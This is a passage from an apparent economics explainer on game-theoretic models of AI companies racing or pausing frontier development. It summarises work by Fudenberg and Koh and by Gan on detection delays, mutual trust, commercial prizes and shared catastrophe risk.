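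In the middle range, the firms can pace without a contract. Each can pace as long as the other does and threaten to race forever after any breach. This threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races, but it works only if a breach is detected soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it, which lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival can react. Using the figures above, with a discount rate of 2 percent and a constant hazard above the threshold, firms can sustain pacing with a detection delay of up to about a year and a half if the hazard is 0.6 percent a year, and nearly seven years if it is 1 percent. Outside evaluators who report on models before release could shorten the delay.

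But greater danger doesn't always favour restraint in this model. If both firms are already above the threshold, a pause leaves them exposed to the hazard until safety catches up. With the same figures, they should pause together only if the wait is shorter than about 23 years at a hazard of 1 percent a year, 44 years at 5 percent and 26 years at 20 percent. Like the longest research project worth starting, this limit rises and then falls as the hazard increases. If safety is too far behind, both firms race because they are unlikely to survive the wait, and each would do so even if it could count on the other to pause.

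### Doubts about the other side

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model of what happens when firms would like to stop together but aren't sure of each other.

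In this model the hazard comes only from developing the technology, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. Stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, both stop before the technology passes the level at which a firm would gain nothing by continuing, even if its rival's technology stayed frozen. A higher hazard lowers that level.

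Now suppose that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and that the rival may be a type that never stops. A firm that stops first may lose profits to such a rival and still face the catastrophe. The firms can try to stop at the same moment, but then each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, the hazard is 100 percent a year while anyone is developing and the discount rate is 10 percent. A firm's profits grow by 50 percent a year through its own development and shrink by 25 percent through its rival's. If news of a stop takes two years on average, their formulas give these results:

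| Each firm's estimate of the chance that its rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until the catastrophe |
| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and stopping at once remains possible |

At an estimate of 50 percent, two rational firms have at most about a 4 percent chance of racing forever. If the hazard doubles to 200 percent a year, the limits fall to about 2 and 7 percent. It takes surprisingly little trust to stop a very dangerous race. A firm that stops beside a reckless rival loses less when the danger is greater, because the catastrophe would soon have ended its profits anyway. Expecting an early catastrophe therefore makes these firms more willing to stop, while rivalry and mistrust keep them racing.

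Quicker news of what a rival is doing can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes three years on average, the firms can stop together. If it takes one year, each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that it is tempted to continue, and both race until the catastrophe. If it takes six months, a firm can risk stopping first because a rational rival will soon follow. When trust is very low, a small improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none.

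These results depend on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. If finished systems remained dangerous, as they do in Gan's models, two firms that stopped would still face a hazard, so they would gain less from stopping.

### How much of the haste comes from the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) puts three rival companies into the 18-month scenario with a 75 percent risk. Each chooses how much computing power to devote to capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the future value of all three. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

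If all three companies delay by one month, nobody's odds of winning the prize change. The only loss is that the payoff arrives a month later, which lowers its value by 0.25 percent at Gan's discount rate. They should accept the delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by more than 0.0025. A company that delays alone also loses some of its chance at the prize, which raises its total loss to 2.75 percent, and it removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. So it accepts only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard by more than three times 0.0275, or about 0.083, which is 33 times the joint requirement.

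Under a common rule that maximises the companies' combined payoff, development takes 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe is 6 percent instead of 75. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each company still chose for itself, the risk would be 12 percent, which suggests the prize explains over nine-tenths of the difference in risk. But if each company already had to count all the hazard it creates, removing the prize would account for only 39 percent of the difference. The average of the two calculations is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the full-speed risk is 25 percent. The prize and the shared hazard reinforce each other, so no single figure can separate their effects.

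Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would put half of their computing power into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that share, but it can't show that real companies race because of a prize.

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three companies cuts capability research to the level that the rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. More safety research also loses some of its effect. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, they would raise capability research to 75 percent, and the risk would be 54 percent. The risk would be 4 percent with the same safety spending and a common limit on speed.

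Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Its voluntary terms include safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Alternatively, every company could publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all the others and add to a danger that it bears in full. In the model, this slows development as much as the common rule does, but in practice companies would publish late, leave out some research and help foreign rivals.

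Gan's results also separate the effect of an early catastrophe from the effect of the prize. Suppose development at full speed takes 9 months instead of 18 but carries the same 75 percent risk. A month's delay then exposes the companies to more danger at each level of capability, while the safety knowledge it brings is worth about as much as before. The delay therefore reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.046 instead of 0.083, measured at the original level of research. Even with the same prize, the companies race faster because the closer danger makes them less willing to delay for safety.
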